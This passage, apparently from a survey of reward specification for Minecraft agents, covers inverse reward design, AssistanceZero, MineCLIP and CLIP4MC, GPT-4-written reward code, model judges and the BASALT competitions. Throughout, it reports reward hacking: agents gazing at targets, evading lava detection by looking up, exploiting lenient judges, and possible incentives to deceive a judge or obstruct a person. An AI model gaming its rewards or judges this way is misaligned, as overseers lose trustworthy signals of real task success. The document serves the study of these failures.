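Continuing to ask for judgements as the agent changes also helps. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training on Pong, a tennis-like game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally endlessly. The reward network hadn't learned enough about scoring from the early clips, and there were no later comparisons to correct it.

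### From a reward somebody has already written

Even a flawed reward function contains a good deal of information about what its designer wants. Shah and colleagues took their view that a written reward is evidence of the designer's wishes from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The idea is to work out which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write that reward, given the situations she had in mind.

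Suppose a route's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass or on dirt. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designer wrote and $w^*$ the weights she really wants. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in the designer's test environment $\tilde M$. The model of the designer is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

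In words, she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the situations she tested. Here $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums how well each reward the designer could have written would have served the goal $w^*$. Without it, the calculation would favour goals under which nearly any behaviour scores well.

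Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, who designs a robot to reach a target and stay off the grass. Her test map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The robot then has to work on a map that is 5 percent lava, a terrain she never considered. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava. The test map had no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour there. The calculation therefore leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as it was before Alice wrote her reward.

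#### A mining agent meets lava

The same thing could happen to a Minecraft agent that plans its route on a map. Suppose its designer has tested it only in shallow tunnels without lava. It earns 5 points for reaching some ore and loses 0.1 for each step. Deeper down, the direct route takes five steps and crosses two blocks of lava, while a safe route takes twelve steps. Say that weights of −10, 0 and +10 per block of lava are equally likely:

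| Weight on lava | Direct route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15.5 | 3.8 |
| 0, as written | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| +10 | 24.5 | 3.8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.8 |

An agent that takes the reward literally crosses the lava, and so does one that is uncertain about the intended reward but maximises the average over the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the one that avoids the lava.

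An agent that learned by trial and error would probably discover that lava kills it and ends its chance of further reward. The method could be more useful for avoiding harm that doesn't reduce the agent's reward, such as tunnelling through a farm when the designer's test worlds had no farms.

Another experiment tested a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain on the training map, but on the test map one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The agent couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both registered correctly. Phantom crafting in Minecraft had a similar structure, because an item in the inventory and a crafting event in the game's records normally occur together. An agent that was unsure which one mattered would have had a reason to prefer crafting that produced both.

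In experiments, agents that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than agents that took the reward literally. This held even when the agents received 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava. When the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted terrain into the known types, both kinds of agent did worse, because the program could misclassify lava as the target.

#### Good designers and pots of gold

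The weak point is the assumption that the written reward works well in the situations the designer had in mind. The rewards for the boat that circled in a lagoon and the StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover both failed in the games they were written for. A program that made this assumption would take the boat's circling as evidence that its designers wanted it to circle. Lowering $\beta$ makes the program rely less on the assumption, but it then also learns less from good rewards.

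Caution can also make an agent avoid things its designer would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. Similarly, a mining agent whose test worlds had contained no diamonds might walk around the first one it found. The researchers expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important here, since a single answer about lava or diamonds would remove the uncertainty.

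They also used only weighted sums of features, a simple model of designers' errors and small maps on which a program could plan exactly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the restriction to weighted sums. It requires only an initial probability for each possible true reward and a workable way to update these probabilities approximately. Even that is hard for the village house, because the true reward has to be among the possibilities the program considers.

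### From working together

In the methods so far, a person provides evidence and the agent then acts on it. In an assistance game, the two act in the same world at the same time and share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant has to work out the goal while it helps. Its aim is to make the expected total of the shared reward as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right], \qquad r_t = R_\theta(s_t, h_t, m_t)$$

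Here $r_t$ is the shared reward at step $t$ of $T$. It depends on the state $s_t$, the human's action $h_t$, the assistant's action $m_t$ and the goal $\theta$. The human's policy can depend on $\theta$, while the assistant's can depend only on what has happened so far.

Suppose a person and an assistant are building a house, and each correct block earns 1 point while each wrong one loses 1. If the assistant thinks there is a probability $p$ that the wall needs another layer, placing a block there earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. At 40 percent, it expects to lose 0.2 points, so it does better to work elsewhere. If the person starts the layer and the probability rises to 95 percent, the assistant can expect to gain 0.9 points from the next block. The assistant therefore has a reason to watch what she does, even though watching earns no points directly.

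#### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved such games only on small flat grids with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft-like game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person and an assistant build together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types and over 20,000 possible actions. The goal is a house from a collection of houses that people built in Minecraft. The person sees the house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant doesn't see it.

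Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed or broke were mistakes, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly. But they warn that this change makes it a different game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by keeping the person from placing blocks that it could place itself. Even their best version of PPO built only 7 percent of the house.

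AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Its neural network estimates which block belongs at each position, what the person will do next, which actions look promising, and how much reward remains. A search program then uses these estimates to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

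The assistant needs a simulated person to practise with, and the choice of simulation mattered a great deal. Real people completed 42 percent of a house in five minutes. Simulations that maximised the reward, with or without some noise, completed at least 96 percent and predicted people's actions badly. Assistants that trained with them did worst. This is direct evidence that the near-optimal player often assumed in inverse reinforcement learning can be a poor model of a real one. Simulations that only imitated people accumulated too many errors and completed 18 percent or less. The best simulation combined imitation with planning and completed 44 percent, although Laidlaw and colleagues built it from only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

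They compared the resulting assistant with one that copied a human assistant, first in simulation and then with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone and with each of three assistants in random order. The table combines results from the two tests.

| Assistant | Share of house built, in simulation | Simulated person's actions | Helpfulness out of 5, rated by people |
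|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Copies a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

People also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it often broke the others itself. The copying assistant may have been at a disadvantage, since only half of the 18 sessions showed it how a human assistant behaves. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with an agent trained on people's choices between clips, because a single step to the left or right is hard to judge on its own.

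#### Who knows the goal?

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people, because the reward depends on the real goal, not on anyone's approval. This is true in their game. An assistant that hid a misplaced block behind a wall would still lose a point, whereas the robot hand earned reward for a grasp that never happened.

But the reward can be independent of appearances only because the training program compares every block with the blueprint. An assistant for the village house would need to practise on many examples of what people might want, with a program that could measure how well each result met the wish, but "a house that suits the village" has no blueprint to compare against. The person in the game also knows exactly what she wants from the start, while real builders often change their minds halfway through.

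For tasks without a blueprint, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest describing the goals in ordinary language. One language model would play the person, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have no incentive to mislead the simulated person, but it could still gain by misleading the judge.

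## Can models trained on video and text supply the reward?

The methods so far require people to write a formula, record the task or answer questions about it. Minecraft players have already posted an enormous number of videos in which they explain what they are doing. A model trained on these videos and the accompanying speech might recognise a suitable house even though nobody has defined one. The designer could then write a sentence, such as "build a house that suits the village", and leave the scoring to the model.

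Researchers have tried measuring how well a video matches a sentence, having a language model write code for the reward function, and asking a model whether an agent has carried out an instruction. These methods may remove the difficulty of specifying the task, or they may only shift it to the wording of the request and the reliability of the model.

### Matching video to a sentence

For *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos from YouTube, totaling 33 years of footage. They searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items, and cut out 640,000 clips of up to 16 seconds, each paired with the words spoken around the same time. They used these pairs to train MineCLIP, starting from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions.

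MineCLIP turns 16 frames of video into a list of numbers $z_v$, and a sentence into another list $z_t$ of the same length. Training makes a clip's list similar to that of its own transcript and unlike those of other transcripts. For each clip, it raises the probability

$$P = \frac{\exp(z_v \cdot z_t^{+}/\lambda)}{\sum_{z}\exp(z_v \cdot z/\lambda)}$$

where $z_t^{+}$ is the clip's own transcript, the sum runs over that transcript and the others in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets how much small differences count. Nobody has to label anything, because the players' own narration supplies the pairs.

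To use the model as a reward, the designer writes the goal, such as "shear a sheep", and some alternatives, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". At each step, MineCLIP compares the last 16 frames with all $N$ sentences and gives a probability $P_G$ that the goal is the one that fits. The reward is

$$r = \max\left(P_G - \tfrac{1}{N},\, 0\right)$$

With four sentences, guessing would give each a probability of 0.25. Subtracting this from a $P_G$ of 0.7 leaves a reward of 0.45, while a $P_G$ of 0.2 gives no reward because it is below 0.25. Without the subtraction, the success rate fell from 64.5 to 8.6 percent for milking a cow and from 83.5 percent to zero for hunting one.

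Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with rewards they wrote by hand. For hunting a cow, the hand-written reward gave 5 points for each hit, 1 point for each unit of distance the agent moved closer, and 200 points for the kill. The table shows success rates.

| Task | MineCLIP and a reward for success | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
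| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

MineDojo calls MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the two are equal, since there were only eight tasks, results varied widely between training runs, and the average success rates were 37 percent for MineCLIP and 45 percent for the hand-written rewards. MineCLIP's advantage over the sparse reward is much clearer. But on all eight tasks a program still checked for success and rewarded it, so MineCLIP helped the agent learn tasks that someone had already specified.

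For four other tasks (finding a portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet), MineCLIP was the only reward. Fan and colleagues also used MineCLIP to judge whether attempts succeeded, and it counted 33 to 98 percent of them as successes. They checked its judgments against human labels on 100 successes and 100 failures per task. Its F1 scores on these four tasks were between 97 and 100. An F1 score combines the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded with the share of real successes that the model accepted.

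They also tried harder goals, using clips from YouTube. The scores were 91 for "build a fence" and 64 for "build a house". A program that accepted every clip would score 67 if half the clips showed the goal.

### A high score for looking at the cow

Fan and colleagues noticed that, for objects that stay still, an agent could learn to stare at the object and never go up to it. For those tasks they rewarded the change in the score instead:

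$$r_t = P_{G,t} - P_{G,t-1}$$

An agent that raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8 now earns 0.6 in total, and nothing more for standing there. This is almost a potential-based bonus with the score as the potential, so we can work out what it does to the best policy. In an episode that never ends, the return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(P_{G,t+1}-P_{G,t}\right) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_{G,t+1} \;-\; P_{G,0}$$

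The sum on the right is the return from using the score as the reward at every step. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order. Rewarding the change may make learning easier, and it removes the reason to postpone the end of an episode. But the agent still has no reason to approach its target if the score doesn't rise as the agent gets closer.

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* that MineCLIP's reward was similarly high whenever the target was in view, so it often didn't rise as the agent got closer. This matters most in hunting, because a cow runs away when the agent hits it and the agent has to chase it. When the task was to hunt a chicken, the agent kept looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues blame the training data, in which the words often don't match what is on the screen.

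They cleaned the data and trained a new model, CLIP4MC, whose score was meant to rise as the agent got closer. To do this, they estimated how much of the picture the named creature filled, and deliberately spoiled some of the pairs in which it was small. They swapped the matching clip for a random one with probability

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5\,\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{A}{\tau A_0}\right)$$

where $A$ is the creature's area on the screen, $A_0$ is the area of the whole picture and $\tau$ is a threshold. If a cow fills half the threshold area, its clip gets swapped one time in four. The model thus learns to be less confident about distant cows. Jiang and colleagues had first tried giving such pairs less weight in training, but the model still learned to separate matches from mismatches just as firmly.

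| Success rate | Released MineCLIP | MineCLIP retrained on cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt a cow | 11.6% | 17.3% | 39.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5% | 33.0% | 45.9% |
| Hunt a pig | 1.5% | 14.1% | 30.6% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0% | 15.3% | 26.1% |

The three models did about equally well at milking cows and shearing sheep, which involve no chase. The 11.6 percent for hunting a cow is far below the 83.5 percent that Fan and colleagues reported for MineCLIP, but the two teams trained their agents differently, so only comparisons within each table mean much.

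Over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the correlation between the reward and the cow's size on the screen was 0.62 for the released MineCLIP and 0.81 for CLIP4MC. But size is also a proxy, which suits hunting because an agent has to be close to an animal to hit it. An agent that stood facing a cow at close range and did nothing would presumably also score well, and a house can fill the screen without suiting its village. Jiang and colleagues improved the reward by building their own idea of progress into the training data, where it is harder to see than in a formula.

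Such scores miss other things besides distance. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested similarity rewards in three games, including Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They took recordings that matched their instructions and broke the match by playing the recording backwards, putting "do not" in front of the instruction, swapping two steps or cutting one off, but the scores stayed high. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents exploited this by making easy moves in the right direction and skipping actions that needed careful timing. Agents with similarity rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for novelty.

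### Letting a language model write the code

When a similarity score is too high, nobody can look inside it and find the line at fault. Code is easier to inspect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, had the language model GPT-4 write Minecraft reward functions in Python, using three sets of instructions:

1. The *designer* receives a description of the task and writes the function. The function can use the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, changes in the inventory, the agent's health and its past positions. It can also store notes from one step to the next.
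2. The *critic* checks the code for errors and for mismatches with the task, and sends it back if necessary, up to three times. In one example of the kind of mistake it should catch, the code looks for "magma" when the game's name for the block is "lava".
3. The *trajectory analyser* reads the last 32 steps of ten failed episodes after the agent has trained, and suggests what went wrong. The designer then revises the function.

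GPT-4 chooses only whether each part of the reward is positive, negative or zero. The *sparse* part covers final success and disasters such as death, and the *dense* part covers everything along the way:

$$R = \operatorname{sgn}(\text{sparse}) + 0.1\,\operatorname{sgn}(\text{dense})$$

Li and colleagues fixed the sizes of the rewards so that GPT-4 could concentrate on which situations to reward. The dense reward can arrive at every step, so with their discount factor of 0.99, a constant 0.1 adds up to $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$, ten times the reward for success. If success ends the episode, an agent that could collect the dense reward indefinitely would get more reward by never finding a diamond. The trained agents didn't do this. Li and colleagues trained them only briefly and used a KL penalty to keep them close to a policy that could already play the game.

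#### Three attempts at lava

The agent's task was to find diamond ore underground, starting with an iron pickaxe. GPT-4's first reward function rewarded movement, so the agent collected the reward by moving back and forth. The analyser detected this, and the designer changed the code to reward the agent for visiting new places.

The agent then kept dying in lava, even though the first function already penalised lost health, so the designer added a penalty for having lava in view. The agent learned to look up or down until the lava left the screen, which stopped it from exploring properly. In the third revision, the designer also limited how far up or down the agent could look. The agent could then get lava out of view only by turning left or right, which took it round the lava and let it continue searching.

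A person writing the reward might well have made the same three mistakes. GPT-4 was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, but it found the faults only after an agent had exploited them. The final rule still penalises the agent for seeing lava, which is a proxy for touching it.

#### What the generated rewards achieved

| Reward | Finds diamond ore | Reaches a tree | Reaches a cow |
|---|---|---|---|
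| None (imitation only) | 38.9% | 2.5% | 22.4% |
| Success only | 0.5% | 4.3% | 12.6% |
| Curiosity | 39.3% | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| MineCLIP | 40.5% | 65.6% | 44.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 45.2% | 73.4% | 56.3% |

While searching for ore, the agent also escaped from lava in 70 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent after imitation alone. When Li and colleagues used generated rewards for several steps of the full diamond task, the success rate in forests rose from 28.8 to 36.5 percent. These figures can't be compared with VPT's, because crafting takes a single action in this version of the game.

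The table has no row for a dense reward written by a person. Li and colleagues list a "naive handcraft" method, but that is a fixed rule for moving around, so we can't tell from their results whether GPT-4 writes better rewards than an experienced designer. There is some evidence from robotics that it does. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward code from Eureka, another system built on GPT-4, beat experts' rewards in 83 percent of 29 simulated environments. Eureka improves its code by evolutionary search, which needs a way to score each version.

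Li and colleagues also tested their system with parts removed. With only the designer, which supplied GPT-4's first draft of the reward, the agent found diamond ore in 35.1 percent of episodes, less often than before it had any reward. Adding the critic raised this to 40.5 percent, and adding the analyser raised it to 45.2 percent. The method therefore depends on finding out which episodes failed. This is simple for diamond ore, because a program can check whether the agent has come within two units of ore that it can see. There is no such check for the village house, and the inputs to the reward function don't describe what a building looks like.

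### Asking a model whether the task is done

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues use GPT-4 to propose Minecraft tasks and write programs to carry them out. To avoid writing a success check for every new task, they have a second copy of GPT-4 judge the results. It reads the task and a written description of the agent's situation, including its inventory and nearby blocks, then decides whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do. Voyager keeps programs that pass and revises those that fail, up to four times. It doesn't update any network's weights, so it uses the verdict to filter programs and not as a training reward.

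For a task such as making a stone shovel, this replaces a check that a programmer could have written in one line. It is useful because programmers don't have to write checks for a thousand other tasks. But Voyager worked from text alone, as *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out, so it had no image from which to judge a house.

Later models can take video as input. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent that plays many 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Two of Google's Gemini models help it practise new games. One sets tasks, and the other scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using written criteria such as whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. Using a small set of recordings, the team adjusted the wording of the criteria until the scores agreed with people's choices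 between pairs of attempts.

They tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had not trained on. At first, the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

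The same model supplied both the reward and all these scores, so we can't tell from the scores how much the agent improved at the tasks and how much it improved only at getting high scores from that model. SIMA Team has better evidence from a separate test, in which people instructed the agent to progress through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. After practice, the agent got considerably further than the original and built a shelter within an hour, so it had evidently learned real skills, whatever errors the scores contained.

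For the main reinforcement learning stage, before any practice in ASKA, the team used tasks that a program could verify instead of relying on Gemini's scores. To test the agent on tasks that a program couldn't check, they had five people rate each video, because raters don't always agree. Many of the automatic checks look for text on the screen. The team revised them so that the text often has to stay there for several seconds, which gives an agent less credit for opening the right menu by accident.

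### How often the judges err

Most of the error rates published in 2026 come from robotics and office software, where the judge is again a model that decides from pictures whether a task is complete. These error rates vary widely.

Some models accept far too many failures as successes. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents for the physical world, reports that one model accepted 61 of 101 failed robot runs. *VLAW* (2026) found that asking a model a yes-or-no question produced too many false successes, and reduced them by accepting a run only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8. Other models reject too many successes. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with people on 78 of 100 robot videos, rejecting 90 percent of the failures but also about a third of the successes. *RoboReward* (2026) describes both errors in a Gemini model built for robots. The model gave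 2 points out of 5 when the robot had opened a drawer, and full marks when the robot was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

The best results come from tasks on a computer screen. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a model and two human annotators agreed closely on 518 checkpoints within 100 tasks. The remaining errors came mainly from screenshots that didn't show the relevant evidence. The model accepted some failures when another window covered the evidence, and rejected some successes when the agent reached the right state and then minimised the window. A Minecraft agent that builds a good house and then walks away could lose credit in the same way if the house is out of view.

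Judges also have trouble with agents that finish confidently without having done the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five language models as judges on text tasks and measured how often each ranked a real success above a false one. Guessing would be right half the time, and on one benchmark no model exceeded 65 percent, even with the full task specification. On another benchmark, a separate detector scored 95 percent where the models did little better than guessing, so there was enough evidence to tell most real successes from false ones.

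*WMEval* (2026), the closest test to a game, compared a model's scores with people's on 126 videos of game-like worlds. Both judged whether each scene matched its description, which is easier than judging whether an agent completed a task. The model ranked the systems that made the videos in almost the same order as people did, but its scores were too high, especially for the worst systems. One of these got 0.73 from the model and 0.51 from people, while the best system got 0.92 and 0.90. On this evidence, a model is safer for choosing the better of two attempts than for deciding whether either is good enough.

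#### Why false successes do more damage

Accepting a false success harms training more than missing a real one. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found a large difference when it added each kind of error at random to a correct reward. Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their games.

A calculation with the error rates from *OSCAR* suggests why. Suppose an agent early in training builds an acceptable house once in 100 attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it builds 10 good houses, and the judge accepts about 7 of them. The judge also accepts 99 of the 990 failures, so about 94 percent of the rewards go to failures.

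If the judge's errors are random, the agent can still learn to build good houses. A good house earns 0.66 on average and a bad one 0.10, so building good houses remains the best policy, though the agent needs many attempts to learn this. But a judge's errors are usually systematic. If it accepts any finished front wall, building only the wall earns 1 every time, compared with an average of 0.66 for a good house, and becomes the best policy.

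*When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a robotics experiment in which training on a learned reward raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success caused no significant increase in such failures.

### What the designer still has to specify

The case for these models is that ordinary language can describe tasks that no program can check. SIMA Team also had its agent practise in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that produces scenes as the agent moves through them. These worlds have no inventory or list of blocks to read, yet the agent's scores improved on most tasks, including tasks in kinds of landscape it had not practised in. For the village house, a designer could ask the model whether anything in the village had been harmed, and it might detect a flooded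 field or a walled-up door that nobody had thought to list. If the model is too lenient, the designer can change a sentence or raise a threshold.

People or programs still defined success in most of the results above. A program checked whether the agent had milked the cow or found the ore, and people's preferences determined the wording of SIMA 2's criteria. That wording can matter as much as any number in a reward function, as it did for the NetHack agent that had to find the Oracle. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another example, a judge that accepted 26 percent of failed attempts to place a can. After its designers tuned the instruction on three demonstrations, the judge accepted no failures but recognised only 69 percent of successes.

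Using these models shifts the specification problem from writing a formula to checking a model's verdicts, which is probably an improvement. "The house should match its neighbours" is easier to write than a formula for style, and anyone can compare the model's verdicts with their own. Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on a fixed set of recordings, and most of the error rates above also come from fixed recordings. But an agent in training makes new kinds of attempts, and more and more of whichever kind the model accepts, so designers have to keep repeating the comparison.

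## What happened when teams had to do without a reward function?

In the BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022, only people judged the agents. Teams received the four task descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks, but no reward function. They could train or program their agents almost however they liked.

### From choices to scores

For each comparison, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task from the same starting point, then chose the better attempt or called a draw. The organisers turned these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, which Microsoft developed to match players on Xbox Live. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, treat each player's skill as an unknown number and describe the current estimate by a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A player's performance in a match varies around that skill with standard deviation $\beta$. The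 better performance wins, unless the two are within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of each other, in which case the match is a draw.

After a win, the ratings change as follows, in the form given in *Rapid Skill Capture in a First-Person Shooter* (2014):

$$\mu_w \leftarrow \mu_w + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{c}\,v, \qquad \mu_l \leftarrow \mu_l - \frac{\sigma_l^2}{c}\,v, \qquad c^2 = 2\beta^2 + \sigma_w^2 + \sigma_l^2$$

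Here $w$ is the winner and $l$ the loser. The factor $v$ is larger when the result is more surprising.

Suppose agents A and B are both new. With the standard settings, each starts at $\mu = 25$ and $\sigma = 8.33$, and $\beta$ is 4.17. This gives $c \approx 13.2$ and $v \approx 0.83$. If a judge prefers A, each rating moves by

$$\frac{8.33^2}{13.2} \times 0.83 \approx 4.4$$

so A rises to 29.4 and B falls to 20.6. Both standard deviations shrink to 7.17, according to the documentation of the *TrueSkill* software package. A draw would have left both agents at 25.

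If A wins a rematch, the ratings move by only another 1.8 points, because A was the favourite. If B wins the rematch, the ratings move by 6.0 points, which puts B slightly ahead even though each agent has won once. Ratings based on a few comparisons are therefore unreliable, and the 2021 organisers needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking settled.

They calculated separate ratings for each task and then put them on a common scale:

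$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\max(s, 1)}$$

where $x$ is an agent's rating on the task, and $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on it. An agent's overall score is the average of its four values of $z$. The organisers never divided by less than 1, because when all agents do about equally badly, $s$ is tiny and dividing by it would turn noise into large differences.

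### 2021: three methods, three different strengths

About 300 people registered for the first competition and made 271 submissions, but only ten teams entered all four tasks. Seven of them scored higher on average than the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline. The baseline agent had learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but rarely made one. Shah and colleagues suggest this was because pouring out the water is a tiny fraction of what players do in the recordings.

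| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | Hand-written rules, image classifier, imitation | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 |
| obsidian | Inverse reinforcement learning | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| NotYourRL | Imitation | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Baseline | Behavioural cloning | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 |

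KAIROS divided each task into steps and wrote a program to switch between them. The program used a network trained on about 82,000 hand-labelled images to identify whether the agent was looking at a cave, a mountain, animals, water or something else. A second network, trained by imitation, steered the agent to a promising spot. Most of the rest was scripted. In the cave task, the agent threw its snowball as soon as the first network detected a cave with high confidence. KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, since its scores on the other three tasks average slightly below zero.

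The team obsidian used almost no hand-written knowledge of the tasks. Its method, IQ-Learn, uses demonstrations to estimate the value of each action, and these estimates imply both a reward and a policy. The network also had a memory, which helped the agent stay near its waterfall and end the episode there instead of wandering off. However, the team had to require a minimum level of confidence before the agent could end an episode, to keep it from doing so too early.

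NotYourRL planned to learn a reward from human choices between clips, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but ran out of time to collect them and had a program choose instead. The program always preferred a person's clip to the agent's, the agent's clip to one of random play, and a later clip to an earlier one. The reward network learned to predict these choices with more than 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards didn't visibly improve the agent. A network can evidently tell a skilled player from a clumsy agent without learning much about what the player is trying to do. NotYourRL left the network out and submitted the agent it had trained by imitation. The team expected that human choices would have worked better.

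No team made much progress on the house task, where scores range from −0.12 to 0.18. The organisers divided the original ratings by at least 1, and the narrow range implies that $s$ was below 1, so those ratings were at most this far apart. TrueSkill's uncertainty about a single entry was typically around 0.7, so the ranking on this task is mostly noise. Even the cave task, which the organisers had intended as the easy one, was far from solved. The best entries clearly beat the baseline, but Shah and colleagues write that these entries succeeded much less often than people do.

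### 2022: a better starting point

For the second competition, the organisers gave every team the VPT model, so agents could already walk around and explore. Participation rose to 446 people in 63 teams, with 504 submissions. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* attributes part of the increase to an introductory task, making a diamond shovel, which had an ordinary reward function. This time the organisers also had judges rate two expert players and an agent that acted at random.

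| Entry | Main method | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp | Hand-written rules, image recognition, imitation | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying from the most similar recorded situation | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite | Behavioural cloning with more weight on rare actions | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
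| KAIROS | Imitation and human preferences | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human preferences | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Baseline | Behavioural cloning from VPT | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | – | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |
| Human 1 | – | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Human 2 | – | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

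Scores in this table can't be compared with those from 2021, because each score depends on who else was in the pool.

GoUp noticed that all four tasks require the agent to walk around, find a target and then do something there. For the walking, the team used a VPT model that it had trained further on the cave recordings. Networks trained on about 26,000 labelled images recognised caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground. Scripts did the building, using fixed sequences of key presses for the house's pillars, walls and doors. While building the house, the program used straight lines in the picture to keep the agent facing the right way. If a site turned out not to be flat, the agent dug or placed blocks to level it, and moved on if that failed.

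UniTeam had its agent search the recordings for the moment most like its current situation, then copy what the player did next. The agent searched again when the two situations differed too much, or after 128 steps. The third team, voggite, gave rare actions more weight in training, which addresses the baseline's problem with pouring water. The team also wrote some rules by hand, such as one that made the agent more likely to climb down to take its picture after emptying the bucket.

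Agents came closest to success on the waterfall task, where GoUp's agent trailed the lower-rated human by 0.73, compared with 1.17 on the house task. On the cave task, the best agent was 1.38 behind. GoUp's agent was reasonably good at reaching areas where caves are likely, but *BEDD* suggests that it may have struggled to recognise them.

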